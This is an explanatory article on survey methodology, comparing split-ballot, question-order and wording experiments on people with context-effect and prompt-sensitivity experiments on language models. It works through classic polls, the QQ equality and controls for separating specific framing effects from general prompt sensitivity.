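# What survey methodology teaches about controls for context-effect experiments on language models

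## Split-ballot experiments and their counterpart in language models

A context effect is a change in someone's answer to a question caused by its wording, its answer options or the text around it. Survey researchers have studied these effects for about eighty years, mostly by randomly varying a question's order, wording or surrounding text and measuring how much the answers change. In the past few years, researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some use the models as cheap substitutes for human respondents. Others study the models themselves, for instance to learn whether they answer differently after a threat or a compliment.

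Both groups face the difficulty that LLMs often change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on LLMs, describes studies of moral dilemmas in which GPT models appeared to prefer saving more lives and to put humans before animals. When two other researchers, Oh and Demberg, relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. Anyone who had changed the labels and the story together would probably have attributed the reversals to the story. The central problem in these experiments is therefore to separate the effect of a particular framing from a model's tendency to change its answer after almost any edit to its prompt.

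### Two halves of a sample

The basic tool of survey researchers is the split-ballot experiment, which gives randomly chosen parts of a sample different versions of a question or questionnaire. Each version is one arm of the experiment. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else. A difference between their answers therefore reflects the difference between the versions, "plus some random noise", according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide for social scientists.

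A Gallup poll from September 1997 shows the arithmetic. Gallup asked half of its respondents about Bill Clinton first and Al Gore second, and asked the other half in the opposite order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results: 50% called Clinton honest and trustworthy when his name came first, and 57% did so when it came after Gore's. The difference is 7 percentage points. To judge whether chance could have produced it, one needs its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary from one random split to the next:

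standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If each half had 500 people, the standard error would be √(0.50 × 0.50/500 + 0.57 × 0.43/500), or about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the 7-point difference, from 0.8 to 13.2 points, so it just excludes zero. With 250 people in each half, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would run from about −2 to 16, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

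A split ballot can show that the form of a question affects the answers, but not which version comes closer to public opinion, or whether either does. Kalton and Schuman (1982) stress this limit in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, their review for the Royal Statistical Society. Researchers can check an answer about hourly pay against a payslip, but no record exists of what someone thinks about crime. In one experiment they describe, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Other respondents were given the reversed statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed. If the form of the question had no influence, the two shares should match, but they differ by 16 points.

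The manipulations are of three kinds. Order experiments ask the same questions in a different sequence, as Gallup did. Wording experiments change the question or its answer options, for example by asking some respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". Priming experiments keep the question the same but first present something, such as a picture or a news story, that brings a topic to the respondent's mind.

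### A language model as respondent

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares the rest of the procedure to rolling dice repeatedly. The program draws a token, appends it to the input text and starts again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. A model's answer to a survey question is the result of a series of these draws.

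The prompt is the text that the experimenter supplies. Most chat models also accept a system prompt, which gives separate instructions for the whole conversation. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) used one to assign a model the role of a shopper with a given age, occupation and income, and to tell it to answer only yes or no. The conversation history consists of the earlier questions and answers. A model has access to this history only if someone sends it. According to Anthropic's documentation for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, the interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so the programmer sends the full conversation each time. The programmer can also make up the model's side of the conversation, since earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude".

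Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the program draws each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields nearly the same answer every time. Higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Experimenters have often chosen the temperature themselves, but not every model now lets them. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. OpenRouter reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7.

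An experimenter can measure a model's tendency to say yes either by repeated sampling (sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers) or by reading the next-token probabilities at the point where the answer begins. If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the experimenter rescales the pair to 0.60 and 0.40. Reading the probabilities takes far fewer requests where the provider reveals them, but it suits current models less well than older ones because many now write out some reasoning before they answer. In one example in Anthropic's documentation, a one-letter answer takes 32 tokens of output because "thinking" tokens come first. The probability of the letter then depends on whatever reasoning came before it.

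The probabilities may also carry little information. When Kang asked a small open Qwen model pairs of yes/no questions, its answers were close to certain for 17 of 18 pairs. This saturation makes a shift in either direction hard to measure.

### What carries over and what does not

Survey researchers split their samples because they can't ask the same person both versions of a question as if for the first time. Some ask both anyway, in a within-subject design, which gives more precise estimates because each person serves as their own comparison. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 227 people rated government spending on "welfare" and then on "assistance to the poor", while 226 people did so in the reverse order. Using only the first answers, support on a three-point scale was 0.289 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance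 to the poor", with a standard error of 0.070. Using both answers, the difference was 0.278 points, with a standard error of 0.033. An experiment on separate groups would need more than four times as many people to match that precision.

When people answer both versions, seeing the first may change how they react to the second, which is called carryover. Liu and Zhang show that the estimate from both answers equals the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two sequences. Equal carryover in both directions therefore adds no bias, but unequal carryover biases the result however large the sample, and the usual statistical test often fails to detect it. In practice, the effect of carryover seems to be modest. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known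 experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the effects slightly but consistently, and the researchers judged the gain in precision worth it in most cases.

The trade-off disappears with a language model. The experimenter sends the two versions as separate requests, neither of which contains the other, so the second answer cannot depend on the first. The same model answers both, so an unlucky split cannot put different kinds of respondent in the two arms. Randomisation is still useful, however. Lin warns that a provider may update a model without notice between two rounds of data collection, which can make a difference between two models look like an effect of the prompt. Mixing the versions in random order within one session, at identical settings, is an easy way to guard against this.

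Researchers can also control a model's conversation history, which allows experiments that no interviewer could run. To study how a first answer affects a second, Kang writes "yes" into the history as the model's own reply to the first question and measures the probabilities of its answers to the second. Kang then changes the "yes" to "no" and measures them again. A human respondent gives only one first answer, so the researcher can't learn how the same person would have answered the second question after giving the other.

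The population does not carry over from surveys to language models. Gallup's 57% means that about 57 in every hundred people called Clinton honest. If a model answers yes in 57% of a thousand samples, the figure describes how one respondent tends to answer one prompt. Lin grants that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from that single model, but they are not independent in the way that different people are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a companion to the review, calls it pseudoreplication to count them as separate participants.

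When five hundred people read an awkward phrase, their purely personal interpretations tend to average out. A model's odd reaction to the phrase recurs across samples, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

### Three parts of an observed change

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether telling a model about an audit makes it admit uncertainty more often. The experimenter asks the model a set of hard questions with and without an added sentence saying that someone will audit the answers, then compares the share of answers in which the model says it is unsure.

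Whatever difference appears between the two arms has three possible sources:

observed change = specific effect + general prompt sensitivity + sampling noise

The specific effect is the part due to the content the experimenter meant to vary, here the news of an audit. General prompt sensitivity is the model's tendency to change its answers after any edit to the prompt, regardless of the edit's content. The added sentence makes the prompt longer and moves the question further from the start, as a sentence about the weather would. Sampling noise comes from the random draw of tokens.

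Adding text without new content to a survey question can have a definite effect on people's answers, though survey textbooks usually include only two terms, an effect and noise. Kalton and Schuman report experiments in which Cannell and colleagues padded the question "What health problems have you had in the past year?" with redundant sentences that announced the topic and said that everyone in the survey gets this question. Respondents to the padded version reported more health problems. The researchers suggested that the padding helped people understand the question, gave them time to think, or made the question seem important. An experimenter may therefore have trouble writing a neutral edit.

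For language models, the middle term, the shift caused by the mere presence of an extra sentence, can be much larger than the others, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. With shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference between versions is about 2.2 percentage points at 1,000 samples per version and 0.7 at 10,000. The shift stays the same size, so it looks more statistically significant as the sample grows.

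Helm and Priebe showed this with a comparison where the specific effect was zero by construction. Their simulated shoppers read a customer's remark about wanting to buy sneakers and said whether they would be interested too. The experimenters wrote 50 paraphrases of the remark, split them into two sets and tested the sets against each other as if they were rival advertisements. Standard tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in more than 80% of runs under some settings, and drawing more answers per paraphrase made the problem worse. An experiment with only two arms cannot avoid this problem, because it yields one observed difference for three unknown quantities. More samples can make the noise negligible, but separating the other two quantities requires more arms or more wordings.

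The three-part sum is a first approximation. Helm and Priebe use a similar breakdown in their statistical model, with one term for the message and others for the particular paraphrase, but they add the terms on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. The choice of scale matters little in the middle of the percentage range but a lot near the ends. If a language model says yes 90% of the time, an influence that raises the log-odds by 1 lifts that share to 96.1%, a gain of 6.1 points. Adding the gains from two such influences would predict 102.2%, which is impossible, while adding their effects on the log-odds scale predicts 98.5%.

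The sum also treats the specific effect as fixed, although news of an audit may have a larger effect in a terse prompt than in one that already asks for care. General prompt sensitivity cannot be measured once and subtracted, because each edit shifts the results by a different amount, upward or downward. That shift can hide a real effect of the audit sentence as easily as it can be mistaken for one.

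## Question order: how earlier questions change later answers

In an order experiment, a difference between the two halves of the sample must come either from the content of the earlier questions or simply from something having come earlier. Researchers have found such differences much easier to produce than to explain.

### The classic experiments

The largest of the well-known effects dates from 1948, when interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) traces the effect to the norm of evenhandedness. Someone who has just said that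 American reporters should be let in notices that fairness requires the same for Communist reporters. People who are asked about Communist reporters first are more likely to answer from their feelings about communism.

In the 1997 Clinton and Gore poll, Clinton's rating rose from 50% when the question about him came first to 57% when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. Kang points out that the gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3. Survey researchers call it assimilation when the answers to two questions move closer together, as they did here, and a contrast effect when they move apart.

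Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a contrast effect in 1979 with two questions about legal abortion. One concerned a married woman who does not want any more children, and the other concerned a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for the married woman's right to an abortion was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it followed the one about birth defects. Support in the case of a birth defect hardly changed, at 84.0% when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second.

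Researchers have proposed two explanations. According to the subtraction account, people who have just answered the question about birth defects assume that the interviewer is now asking about other reasons, so they leave birth defects out when they think about the married woman. According to the perceptual contrast account, her reason looks weaker next to a very strong one, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

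Part-whole experiments ask about both a whole and one of its parts. In December 2008, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Right after a question about George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% without that question. Pew classifies this as a contrast effect, but one could as easily call it assimilation if thinking about an unpopular president made people view the country more negatively.

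Studies of the best-known part-whole pair, marital and general happiness, have found order effects in opposite directions. The survey researcher Norman Bradburn reported fewer "very happy" answers to the general question when it followed the marital one, as if people took it to mean "apart from your marriage". The 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, found the opposite. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reports that among respondents who called their marriage very happy, 56.1% also called themselves very happy overall when the marriage question came first, compared with 47.5% when it came second. With 421 and 177 people in the two groups, the difference is just under two standard errors, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

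### Four stages of answering

The same pair of questions can produce opposite effects because the earlier question can influence several stages of answering the later one. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the available answers. At each stage, the earlier question can pull the later answer towards itself, which they call carryover, or push it away, which they call backfire. These correspond roughly to assimilation and contrast.

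| Stage | Carryover | Backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Earlier questions suggest what an unfamiliar issue is about | People leave out what they have already covered (subtraction) |
| Retrieval | Earlier questions bring related beliefs to mind | People notice the prompting and discount those beliefs |
| Judgment | An earlier question brings up a norm, such as evenhandedness | An extreme earlier case becomes the standard of comparison |
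| Choice of response | People adjust the answer to be consistent | People balance their answers to appear moderate |

The scheme is useful when researchers can use it to predict which change should remove an effect. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, which hardly anyone had heard of. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 8.8% when the same questions were scattered among unrelated ones and 12.5% after neutral questions. Presumably, the block led people to assume the bill was meant to fight inflation. If so, explaining the issue should remove the effect. When the experiment was repeated with another obscure issue, clearer wording did remove it, which places the effect at the interpretation stage.

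Most order experiments include no such test. With eight possible processes, four in each direction, a researcher can explain almost any result after seeing it.

### A test in twelve countries

Stark and colleagues tested the proposed causes by comparing countries. If an effect requires some condition, it should appear in countries that meet the condition and not in others. Between 2013 and 2015, they ran two classic question-order experiments on probability samples totaling 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries.

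One experiment asked whether labor unions, and whether businesses, should be free to spend money on election campaigns. In the 1947 original, support for union spending fell from 23% when that question came first to 16% when it came second, while support for business spending rose from 13% to 24%. Evenhandedness can produce such a shift only where people already favour one side, because otherwise fairness requires no correction. The researchers checked this by comparing support for each side when its question came first. People favoured one side in seven of the 11 samples, and the predicted effect appeared in six of those seven. The exception was Iceland, where support for business spending was already the higher of the two and rose further, from 8.6% to 12.9%, after the question about unions. The effect was absent in all four samples without a preference.

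The results of the abortion experiment were less neat. Subtraction and perceptual contrast both require people to find a birth defect the more compelling reason for an abortion. They did in 11 of 14 samples, and the order effect appeared in 10 of those 11, though only marginally in one American sample. The exception was Japan, where the translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of legally possible.

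In Denmark, however, 91.5% supported the married woman's right to an abortion and 91.4% supported abortion for a birth defect when each question came first. Neither reason looked stronger, yet support for the married woman's right fell to 81.6% when that question came second. In Norway, both shares were 85.9% when each question came first, and support for the married woman's right fell to 75.2% when that question came second. In Sweden, it fell less, from 93.4% to 90.0%.

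Either the proposed cause is wrong, or the test for it was too coarse. Stark and colleagues allow for the second possibility with the example of two stones. Someone who has to call each one light or heavy may call both heavy, even if one weighs much more. Likewise, a yes/no question about abortion may hide a difference between two reasons that nearly everyone accepts. But if the gap between the two reasons caused the order effect, samples with a larger gap should have shown a larger effect, and they did not.

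A null result can be just as hard to interpret. Klein and colleagues repeated the reporters experiment in 36 samples and found a statistically significant effect in only 36% of them. But 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people, and the effect was clear when the team combined all 36.

### What the controls can and cannot rule out

Asking two questions in both orders can show that an answer changes, but not whether the change comes from the question's position or from the content of the question before it. In the Gallup poll, the other question came second only when it followed the question about Gore. Some order effects don't depend on the earlier question's content. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* mentions the rapport that builds during an interview, the fatigue that sets in later, and the tendency of the first item in a list of ratings to get the highest or lowest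 score.

To separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of the earlier question's content, a researcher needs a third group that answers something neutral first. Tourangeau and Rasinski included such a group in an experiment on abortion. Support for legal abortion was highest after questions about women's rights, lowest after questions about traditional values, and in between after neutral ones. Averaging the two orders does not solve the problem either, because an average such as Clinton's 53.5% does not measure how people answer in any one context.

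The first-position baseline is the answer a question receives when no related question precedes it. Without this baseline, Stark and colleagues could not have found the Scandinavian exceptions. But coming first is also a context, so the baseline is not necessarily closer to people's real opinion than a later answer. Someone who would let in Communist reporters only after thinking about fairness may well believe in fairness. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that such changes sometimes last, because the earlier question made people see that a norm was relevant. Even a question that comes first in its pair may follow dozens of others in the questionnaire.

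Buffer items are unrelated questions that researchers put between an earlier question and the one they want to measure, hoping the earlier question's influence will fade. The evidence is mixed. Smith describes experiments in which effects were almost as strong after a large buffer, and a meta-analysis by Tourangeau and colleagues in which intervening items weakened them. Smith suspects the effects that survived were unusually strong to begin with.

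When a buffer removes an order effect, the reason can be unclear. In one of Smith's examples, questions about feeling alienated from society lowered people's confidence in major companies, the first of 13 institutions on a list, but had no significant effect on confidence in the other 12. An order effect may therefore end after a single question. If so, a buffer can remove the effect from the results even when people haven't forgotten the earlier questions.

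Researchers can also check whether an order effect depends on how people answered the earlier question. Smith calls this a conditional order effect and found it in eight of ten experiments. The alienation questions, for instance, included the statement that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed, 11.9% had a great deal of confidence in major companies when the alienation questions came first, and 22.6% did when they came later. Among those who disagreed, the shares were 38.9% and 39.2%. Merely mentioning the topic evidently did not lower confidence, since the people who disagreed had heard the same questions.

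The check counts against subtraction in the case of abortion. People who reject abortion even for a birth defect have no favourable reason to subtract, so order should not affect them. Yet support for abortion for the married woman fell by 12.8 points among them and by 13.1 points among everyone else. This evidence is limited, because the 12.8-point drop comes from only 99 people and has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 26 points. Another team, Bishop and colleagues, asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects.

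Conditional comparisons also lose part of the benefit of randomisation. Smith compares the people who refused Communist reporters under each question order. When the Communist question came first, 74 of 174 people refused, but 40 of 170 did when it came second, because the question about American reporters had changed some minds. The 40 who still refused are probably more determined than the 74, so a difference between the groups may reflect who is in them as well as the question order.

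None of these controls measures how often answers change when the surrounding questions are unrelated to the topic. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, looked for these unintended effects after the survey began using three versions of its questionnaire. Among items whose surrounding questions differed between versions, answers to 3.6% changed significantly in 1988 and 3.4% in 1989, after adjusting for the survey's sampling design. Items with the same surrounding questions in every version served as a negative control, where no effect should appear. Of these, 0.7% changed in 1988 and 1.6% in 1989.

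At a 5% significance level, chance alone could account for this many changes, though Smith judged 11 or 12 of them to be real. With about 500 people per version, shifts of a few points would have gone undetected. The survey also kept closely related questions, which are the most likely to affect each other, in a fixed order. Still, large shifts from unrelated surrounding questions seem to be rare in people. A survey researcher with only two arms can therefore often assume that general sensitivity to context is small, but an experimenter has no comparable reason to assume this about a language model.

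### The QQ equality

In 2013 Wang and Busemeyer proposed a more exact test of order effects, the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). It concerns people whose two answers differ, who say yes to one question and no to the other. According to the equality, their share is the same in both orders:

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers about the two men when asked about Clinton first, and 22.5% did when asked about Gore first. The difference is q = 0.221 − 0.225 = −0.004, even though the ratings of the two men changed by 7 and 8 points between the two orders. Probability theory does not require these two percentages to match, because a different group of people answers in each order.

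One poll cannot establish the equality very precisely. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* reports that Gallup interviewed 1,002 people. With that sample, the standard error of q is about 2.6 points, so the result is compatible with a true discrepancy of 5 points. Stronger evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

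Wang and Busemeyer had derived the equality from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question alters the state that produces the next answer. The good fit therefore looked like support for the model. Kang shows that a much simpler process has the same consequence. Suppose that a share a of people say yes to question A when it comes first, and a share b say yes to B when it comes first. On the second question, people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. The two answers can differ only when people do not repeat, so with A first the chance of a difference is

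(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping a and b does not change this expression, so the chance is the same when B comes first, and the QQ equality holds exactly for any a, b and r. Order effects still occur, because the share who say yes to B when it comes second is b + r(a − b), which is closer to a than b is.

For the Gallup poll, a is 0.50 for Clinton and b is 0.68 for Gore. With r = 0.42, the formula predicts 57.6% for Clinton and 60.4% for Gore when each is asked about second, close to the actual 57% and 60%. But it also predicts that 29% of people will give different answers about the two men, and the poll found 22%. This simple version of the formula ignores that some people trust most politicians and others trust none.

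This is easy to fix. Suppose that 23% of people say yes to both questions in either order and 5% say no to both. Of the remaining 72%, suppose that 38% say yes to Clinton when asked about him first, and 62% say yes to Gore when asked about him first. On the second question, these people repeat their first answer with probability 0.42 and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. The two answers then differ for 22% of the whole sample in both orders, and all four ratings are within a point of Gallup's. Kang proves that such mixtures always satisfy the equality if each group does and if the groups are equally large in both orders, which random assignment ensures on average. So a model without quantum mathematics matches everything in the poll that had seemed to support the quantum model. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) had already objected that ordinary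 probabilities can satisfy an equality of this kind.

Repetition is probably not the full explanation either. If it were, order effects would be larger when the gap between the two first-position ratings was larger. Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation across their datasets (a correlation of 0.04). The equality could not have ruled out repetition because it is consistent with both explanations, so the test had to use a prediction on which they differ.

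Violations of the equality are no easier to interpret. If people repeat a yes more readily than a no, Kang's formula becomes q = (r_no − r_yes)(a − b). With Gallup's ratings and repetition rates of 60% after a yes and 20% after a no, q would be (0.2 − 0.6)(0.50 − 0.68), or about 7 points. The abortion experiment violates the equality. By the counts in Smith's tables, 38% of people answered the two questions differently when the birth-defect question came first and 29% did when it came second, a gap of more than two standard errors. In the reporter experiment, the same calculation gives 10% and 12%, a difference well within chance.

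Another Gallup experiment, about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, also clearly violates the equality. Defenders of the quantum model point out that interviewers read out background information before each question, so people received more than the same questions in a different order. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) accepts that this could explain the violation. But it derives a second equality from the same kind of model that should hold even with the added information, and finds that both the Rose and Jackson data and the Clinton and Gore data strongly violate it. Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and a colleague raise a different problem in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014). People usually repeat their answer when asked the same question again, even after another question in between, and the standard quantum model cannot combine this with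 order effects.

When Kang applied the test to the small Qwen model, 13 of 18 question pairs violated the equality. These violations are hard to attribute to any mechanism because the model was nearly certain of its answers. For some pairs, whether the equality was violated also depended on which letter labeled each answer option.

### Order in experiments on language models

Researchers who send a language model each question in a separate request prevent order effects and get a baseline for how the model answers each question when it comes first. In a single conversation, the model answers the fiftieth question with the previous 49 questions and its own answers in context. To compare the model with published survey results, researchers probably need a single conversation that follows the original order, because the human percentages include any order effects the questionnaire produced.

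Some survey controls work differently on language models. A buffer adds text but leaves the earlier question in the input. Conditional comparisons become cleaner, because the experimenter can write either answer into the history, as Kang does, and so avoid comparing different kinds of respondent.

Using both orders remains essential, but looking only at the average can mislead, as Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*. They gave eight models a survey about affordable housing that 843 Americans had answered. In each run, which was a separate conversation, the model played a person with a given party and housing situation and rated two projects, one an eighth of a mile from home and the other two miles away. Half the runs began with the nearby project.

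The researchers used a four-point scale to measure how much more owners than renters turned against a project when it moved closer. Qwen 2.5 14B came nearest to the human result, with an estimate of −0.242 compared with −0.285 for people. But its estimate was 0.367 higher when the nearby project came first. If the two orders count equally, its estimate was about −0.06 with the nearby project first and −0.43 with the distant one first, so the close match with people depended on averaging two quite different results.

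Order also matters within a single prompt. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two documents with conflicting advice and made it choose between two words. In one example, an official guideline recommends "Agile" and a more recent team update recommends "Waterfall" (both are ways of running a project). The model's choice could depend on how each document is presented (its framing), which document comes first, or a general preference for one of the words.

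Fitch swapped the words as well as the documents, which gives four prompts. Swapping the documents alone would not separate framing from word preference, because "Waterfall" would appear in the team update both times. The last column shows, in log-odds, how strongly the model leaned towards "Waterfall" or its counterpart in the other word pairs. These averages over 13 pairs are calculated from the effects Fitch reports for one of ten prompt templates.

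| Prompt | First document | Second document | Leaning towards "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | +0.80 |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | +1.31 |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.78 |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −1.33 |

To find the effect of framing, one adds the values for the prompts in which the update recommends "Waterfall", subtracts the values for the other two and divides by four: (0.80 + 1.31 + 0.78 + 1.33)/4, or about +1.05. For position, one adds the values for the prompts in which "Waterfall" comes last, subtracts those for the prompts in which it comes first and again divides by four: (0.80 − 1.33 − 1.31 + 0.78)/4, or about −0.27. The negative sign means the model favoured the first document. Both figures measure the distance from a neutral midpoint, so the full difference between conditions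 is twice as large. Moving a word from the guideline to the update multiplies its odds by about 8, and moving it from second to first place multiplies them by about 1.7.

A fourth combination of the same numbers serves as a null check, comparing prompts that open with the guideline to those that open with the update. Its value is (0.80 − 0.78 − 1.31 + 1.33)/4, or +0.01. Each word appears equally often in each role and position, so the order of the documents should not make the model favour "Waterfall", and a value far from zero would point to a flaw in the design. The result is reassuring, but Fitch had already dropped one word pair for failing this check in this template, which makes a value near zero more likely.

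The check also covers only the four prompts in the table, so it could not have revealed that the position effect depends on how the documents are worded. The conflict between the documents was the same in all ten templates, and the model always favoured the first document on average, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Fitch concludes that the size depends on the template and is not a property of the model, so nobody should quote it from a single template.

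## Question wording and answer options

When rewording a question changes people's answers, the new wording may have swayed them, or it may have changed what the question is about. The size of the difference does not show which happened.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1940, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. If everyone gave an answer, the 21-point difference is the share of people who would say no to either question.

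A general habit of saying no could produce this result, but people tended to agree in the crime experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, where about 16% seem to have been ready to agree with either a statement or its reversal. No single habit explains both experiments, so the particular words must matter.

Rugg's own explanation, which Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, instead put the difference down to indifferent people, who want neither to forbid a thing nor to endorse it. They supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Their idea amounts to a scale with two thresholds. Let x be how favourably someone views the speeches. The person says yes to "forbid" if x is below a point f, and yes to "allow" if x is above a higher point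 a. Rugg's figures then become

P(x < f) = 0.54, P(x > a) = 0.25, P(f ≤ x ≤ a) = 0.21

On this account, the verb changes how strong an opinion must be before someone answers yes, but not the opinion itself. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, similarly concluded that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into the answer options. In ten experiments on what those options mean to people, the extreme sound of "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" explained only part of the asymmetry. The answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings. Someone who says no to allowing a speech may want the police to stop it, or may just not want the government to approve of it.

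The asymmetry also appears in some surveys and not in others. Frankovic reports that in New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In the American General Social Survey of the same year, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, a one-point difference. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect was large, but effects varied so much between studies that some should show the opposite.

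Kamoen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other pairs of words. In twelve experiments with about 200 people each, Dutch readers rated a text by answering questions that used either the positive or the negative word from each of 13 pairs. For five pairs, the effect held across the studies, and in all five, readers were more likely to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. Readers rated texts as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal the texts were than when asked how personal they were. But the average ratings for that pair varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.81 points, so the result of one experiment on one pair of words does little to predict the result of the next.

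### Welfare and assistance to the poor

The General Social Survey regularly asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, 64.7% of one group said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3% of another group said it spent too little on "welfare" (Smith, 1987, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*). The gap was similar in 2014, when the figures were 62% and 19% (AP-NORC, 2020).

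Smith tested one suggestion about what "welfare" adds, which was that Americans hear it as a code word for race. If so, racial attitudes should correlate more strongly with opinions about welfare spending than with opinions about the poor. Smith measured this with gamma, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. Across 20 questions about race, gamma averaged 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for the poor in 1984, and 0.254 for welfare and 0.246 for the poor in 1985. Race may influence both opinions, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

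The result was different for taxes. In 1984, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to call their own taxes too high (gamma = −0.186), while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so (gamma = 0.176). The association with welfare disappeared in 1985, but Smith treats that year as an outlier because gamma averaged −0.125 over six surveys. Smith concludes that "welfare" makes people think of cost, waste and bureaucracy as well as need.

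### When two wordings mean the same

In either experiment, any gap between the answers to the two versions is a bias if both versions ask about the same policy. If they ask about different things, someone who answers them differently has understood the questions correctly. Several kinds of evidence, though not dictionary definitions, can settle which case applies.

Comparing correlations, as Smith did, is one way to test whether two questions measure the same opinion. If they do, answers to both should relate to other opinions in the same way, even if one question gets far more yeses. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" fail this test because answers to the two wordings relate differently to opinions on taxes. By contrast, Holleman found similar attitudes behind "forbid" and "allow", which suggests that the two words are different ways of expressing one opinion.

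In the data that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the gap between ratings of "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" hardly shrank when the same people rated both. Someone who thought the two phrases meant the same thing would probably have noticed the inconsistency. An experimenter can also specify what the question refers to, for example by naming the payments and their recipients. If the gap then closes, people had been picturing different programmes.

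These tests may be inconclusive. In three experiments with 655 participants, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* presented arguments for and against topics such as genetically modified organisms and barbecues in public places. People who had to consider forbidding them moved further from their initial position than people who had to consider allowing them. So although people may start with the same attitude under either verb, the choice of verb can lead them to different attitudes once they begin to weigh arguments.

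The same doubt applies to any pair of language model prompts an experimenter calls equivalent. A model that responds differently to the "forbid" and "allow" wordings of a question may be unstable, may have learned a human habit, or may be applying a real distinction between banning something and disapproving of it.

### What the answer options contribute

Agree/disagree statements invite acquiescence, a tendency to agree whatever the statement says. A simple model shows how much of it the crime experiment would require. Suppose that a share s of people agree with anything, and that a share p of the rest blame individuals more than social conditions. Then

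agree with the statement: s + (1 − s)p = 0.596
disagree with its reversal: (1 − s)p = 0.432

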